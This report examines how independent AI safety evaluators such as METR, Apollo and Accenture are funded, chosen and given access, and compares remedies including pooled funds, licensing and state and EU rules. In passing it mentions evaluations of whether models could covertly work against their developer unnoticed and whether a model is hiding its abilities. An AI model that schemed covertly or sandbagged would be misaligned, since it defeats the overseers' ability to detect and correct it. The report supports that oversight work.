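METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic could end its access at any time. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models from the inside. An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than payment. It also needs access to the models and an invitation to come back, and its staff may have worked for the developer or hold its shares. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would end their reliance on developers' fees but would not give them access to unreleased models.

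### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. This is a large sum for an organisation that began as one person's project in 2022, but it is not an annual budget, because commitments can cover several years.

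METR's listed donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction.

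Critics who are not satisfied with this include David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One such tie appears in METR's own list of supporters, which credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. METR's ban covers employees, so it does not apply to an investor who does not work for the company.

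This tie is looser than a fee. METR has many donors, and in May 2026 it published a review that found Anthropic's evidence on automated research weak. Donors could also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction. Most people who fund research on AI catastrophes think they are plausible, and an evaluator that relied on these donors might hesitate to report that a danger had turned out to be small.

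Apollo, which now has venture investors, could end up selling its planned monitoring tools to developers it also assesses. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend that evaluators sell no advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They took the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Selling monitoring software raises the same concern, though it is not quite advice. Apollo's independent directors may limit the conflict but do not remove it.

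Less is public about how SecureBio pays for its work with developers. Anthropic said in September that it was discussing trials of embedded evaluation with nonprofits that would use their own resources, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. SecureBio is a nonprofit and now reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, so it may be funding that work itself, but Anthropic named only METR in its statement.

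Donations have been enough for a handful of small organisations, but they probably could not pay for regular work at every frontier developer. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He thinks evaluators need a viable business model, which in practice means deciding who their customers should be.

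### Free credits and access

METR is not paid for its evaluations, but it does receive help from developers. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for when people use their models. The Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days on site.

METR could probably buy much of this if it had to, since $400,000 is less than 1% of the commitments it announced in August. However, it cannot buy access to unreleased models, because they are not for sale. An evaluator with METR's funding therefore depends on developers more for permission to test these models than for free credits. The credits may matter just as much to a university group with little money.

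In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say that an evaluator controls a resource if it has the resource for the whole funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. A grant meets this condition, but credits from a developer meet it only partly. They also argue that, to be independent, an evaluator must be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep doing so over time, as well as being free to judge and publish.

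Neither METR nor Apollo fully meets those last conditions. For reasons unrelated to fees, METR had no reported access to unreleased models for more than a year after its first tests, and Apollo no longer had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Adan and colleagues applied their scheme to 12 African AI evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and most of these groups had far less money than METR, so the finding may apply less to well-funded evaluators. Like those evaluators, however, METR chooses its own tests but needs a developer's permission to run them on a new model.

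### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers choose their evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be agreeable. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided because no uniform rules limit what developers can demand.

The developer also influences which question the evaluator answers. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 are an example. The choice of organisations drew little criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four good picks but thinks the work falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

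Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

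These are useful questions, and METR can set its own priorities within the run. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four evaluators could do excellent work and still miss a practice or commitment that OpenAI had neglected.

A developer may also want to buy an evaluator. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Declining is a sign of independence, but a start-up's investors would probably remember that a company it assesses once considered buying it.

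### People who move between companies

Evaluators need people who understand how developers build frontier models, and most of those people have worked for a developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. People also move from evaluators to developers, as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni did when they joined OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo.

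Staff moves between AI developers and evaluators can help both sides, because an evaluator who has trained models knows where to look for problems, and a former evaluator inside a company knows what outsiders need. These moves can also make evaluators less critical. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer to a regulator who later joins a firm he used to oversee. They add that former employees of AI companies often hold shares that they cannot sell for some time, so an evaluator may have to keep a stake in a company they assess.

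Share ownership is the easiest of these conflicts to write a rule for. Kalkar and colleagues report that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, excludes people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research has also had a written policy since at least November 2025, when it described its approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*.

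Disclosure works well for shareholdings but poorly for friendships and shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies, who often know the same people and think about AI risk in similar ways. Evaluators also have close ties to one another. Ryan Greenblatt represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

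People in a field who all worry about the same few dangers may overlook others, even if nobody has a financial reason to. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include people from other disciplines and specialists in the settings where customers use AI. This would probably help more than a stricter ban on owning shares, though it would take longer because few such people have experience testing models.

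### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Accenture is the clearest case of an evaluator with a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the arrangement, which the company announced on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. The combined minimum of $2 billion is about 28 times the commitments METR announced in August.

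The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help other companies adopt Anthropic's models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt a product that it also tests for safety. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be bad news for Accenture's consultants as well as Anthropic.

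On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter sets three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it.
- It should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

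Accenture meets the condition on ownership, and there is no public sign that its fee depends on its findings. But it plainly fails the condition on other business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. The letter does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so Anthropic's fee would be acceptable if Accenture did nothing else for the company. This may be too generous, because even a fixed fee depends on the findings if a developer can decline to renew the contract after a bad report.

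Anthropic says it is paying because the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it proposed in June. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for Anthropic's competitors.

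The need is urgent, and Anthropic had no public fund to draw on, which explains why it paid an evaluator but not why it chose a business partner. Accenture's size is a better argument for the choice. It could hire many people quickly, and because it has so many other clients, losing Anthropic's fees would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was a large accounting firm, but its size did not protect it from the pressure to keep a client. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. A large firm can easily survive the loss of one client, but the people who manage that client's account may still be reluctant to lose it.

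According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1, unlike the letter, is for checking whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions. The evaluator should at least be able to send the model any questions it likes, and ideally be able to inspect the model's internals. It should also have enough time, enough computing power to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

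An evaluator can therefore do well on AEF-1 and badly on the letter, or the reverse. Accenture should have ample money and access close to an employee's. SecureBio has no publicly known business with Anthropic comparable to Accenture's, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with control over how it presents its results. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so it presumably accepted these terms because it could not otherwise have done the review.

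### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment and selection affect an auditor's findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and let each factory choose and pay its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's environmental regulator over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

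In an experiment covering 473 factories, the researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Factories in the new system no longer chose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

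Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

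Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the change in the rules is the only likely explanation for the difference. But they changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show whether central payment would have worked without random assignment, or whether either would have worked if nobody had repeated the measurements.

The lesson applies most directly to an evaluator in Accenture's position, whose client chose it and pays it. It applies less to METR, which receives no fee that it could lose. METR's main difficulties have been too little time, too little access and the developer's power over what METR publishes. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions without facing these difficulties.

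Pollution is also easier to check. Gujarat had a numerical limit, and a second person with the same instrument could tell whether the first had lied. Evaluators can repeat some AI tests after a model's release, such as SecureBio's biology questions. But if METR judges that a model is probably not hiding its abilities, no instrument can show whether that judgement is right. Expert judgement leaves more room for an honest evaluator to favour the client without noticing, so independence may matter more with AI, even though it is harder to prove that it helped.

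Another difference is that only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or loss of control. Random assignment works when many firms can do the same job, and a lottery between two or three would change little. The factories also presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports, whereas most AI developers face no regulator with a numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

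### A pooled fund and a neutral body to assign the work

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. Five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million, which could support several organisations of METR's size.

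The formula could undercharge a company that rents its computing power from a cloud provider, because such a company may have little capital spending of its own even if it trains some of the most capable models. A levy based on the cost of training and running models, regardless of who owns the machines, would be fairer but harder to check.

A voluntary fund also leaves the companies with some power over it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money and an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but a company could still stop contributing if it disliked the results. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts, is a voluntary arrangement with stronger safeguards. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it cannot take back, and the trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members. But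 Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time.

For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make companies pay. An oversight body, which could be a government agency or a standalone institution, would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators to companies and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help run the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These tests would be similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

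Compulsory fees have precedents in the United States. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the government's review of their products, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. These are better precedents for charging fees than for assigning evaluators, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's financial regulator can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense, and either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer. AI legislation could start with a similar power, letting a regulator choose the evaluator after a serious incident and leaving routine tests as they are.

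Developers are most likely to object to sharing confidential information with an organisation they did not choose. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check each evaluator's security, and an evaluator that mishandled confidential information could lose its status. A company that refused a request for information would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for much the same reason, and under these rules that outcome would be recorded as a finding.

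Evaluators that depended on assigned contracts might also have less freedom to spend a year on a new kind of test. METR says independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the research it considers most promising. Kalkar and colleagues set aside money for new methods, but they also worry that evaluation could become a business of quick checklists. Donations would still be useful for work that fund administrators had not thought to commission.

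### Licences and legal protection

Licensing would stop unqualified organisations from calling themselves independent AI evaluators. Under Ohio's proposed HB 628, for example, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and uses rigorous methods to get a licence, and the state could later revoke it. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separate licences for different kinds of work, so that an organisation licensed to assess AI tutors would not automatically be licensed to assess hacking ability.

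Licensing AI evaluators is hard because the profession does not yet agree on its methods. It has no recognised exams and few validated tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that licensing bodies begin with what they can already check, such as expertise and quality control, and add requirements as the science improves. Introducing strict rules too early could also shut out small organisations, when there are already too few evaluators.

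Licensing evaluators does little to reduce their incentive to please clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities the banks sold. The government officially recognised these agencies, but a bank that did not get the top rating from one could try another. Many risky securities got top ratings. If AI developers can choose among licensed evaluators, they can also look for one that will give a more favourable assessment.

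Evaluators also need to know that a developer will not sue them or close their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduces an open letter that asks companies to give legal and technical protection to good-faith research on their models, especially those with millions of users. Such protection would mostly help researchers who test public products without an invitation. METR and Apollo already have permission, and their main legal limits come from the contracts they sign.

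The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would protect licensed evaluators from all lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. A small nonprofit could then report a serious problem without fearing a ruinous lawsuit. The draft would also protect a careless evaluator who wrongly declared a model safe. Financial auditors can be sued for negligence, which is one reason they have to be thorough.

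Connecticut offers protection to the companies instead. Under a pilot programme that became law in May 2026, a company that passes an approved evaluation can use the result in its favour in civil cases. This encourages evaluation without requiring it. But because the benefit depends on passing, companies would want the approved evaluator most likely to pass them, and Connecticut can approve up to five.

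### What the rules require

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks a company against a standard or its own commitments. A disclosure rule only requires a company to report what it did. The table sorts the main rules by whether they require evaluation, audit or disclosure. The status of the newer American measures is taken from a survey by Kalkar and colleagues, current as of October 2026.

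| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Disclosure, including how far outside evaluators took part |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028 |
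| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No evaluation; lets evaluators apply for official status |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No evaluation; AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessment of very large frontier developers every six months |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

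The European code comes closest to requiring the independent testing that METR, Apollo and SecureBio do. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. It may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

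The exception for similar models is sensible, since testing every small update would take up too much of the few evaluators' time. The exception for a failed search is more open to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. This second exception also makes the requirement weakest when evaluators are scarce.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement in them. A company could comply by stating that no outsiders took part. Even that statement would help readers of system cards, who otherwise cannot tell whether a card that doesn't mention outside testing left it out or there was none.

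Illinois went further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by a third party that is competent and "financially independent" of them. Who qualifies will depend on how Illinois interprets that phrase. If it excluded every auditor that took a fee from the developer, only evaluators with donors or public money could do the audits, because the law creates no fund to pay for them. If it excluded only auditors that had other business with the developer or owned shares in it, a firm in Accenture's position would probably be excluded, but an ordinary paid auditor would qualify. METR's eligibility could depend on whether free tokens count as income.

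Unlike a test before release, a yearly audit might take place months after a company launched its most dangerous model. The auditor might also find that the company fully complied with a weak safety policy. However, an audit can cover a company's internal use of its models, which a test of one product does not.

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate evaluators rather than developers. SB 813 makes California the first state with a way to recognise independent evaluators, who must show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to hire a recognised evaluator, but another state or an insurer could later require an evaluation by one.

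The FRONTIER AI Act, which has support from both parties, would be the strictest of the American measures if Congress passed it. Evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce would check twice a year whether very large developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has also proposed a draft bill in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that rules focused on such catastrophes neglect more common harms, such as those caused by an unreliable system for screening job applicants. An evaluator might also find it very hard to show that a risk is imminent before anything has happened.

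None of the American laws surveyed requires a developer to let an outsider test a model before release. Until 2028, developers in the United States will mostly decide for themselves whether to allow such testing, guided by public pressure and a White House accord. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and NPR reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. OpenAI presents its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as a way of keeping that pledge. Anthropic could say the same of its contract with Accenture, because the accord is voluntary and each company can decide whether a paid business partner counts as independent.
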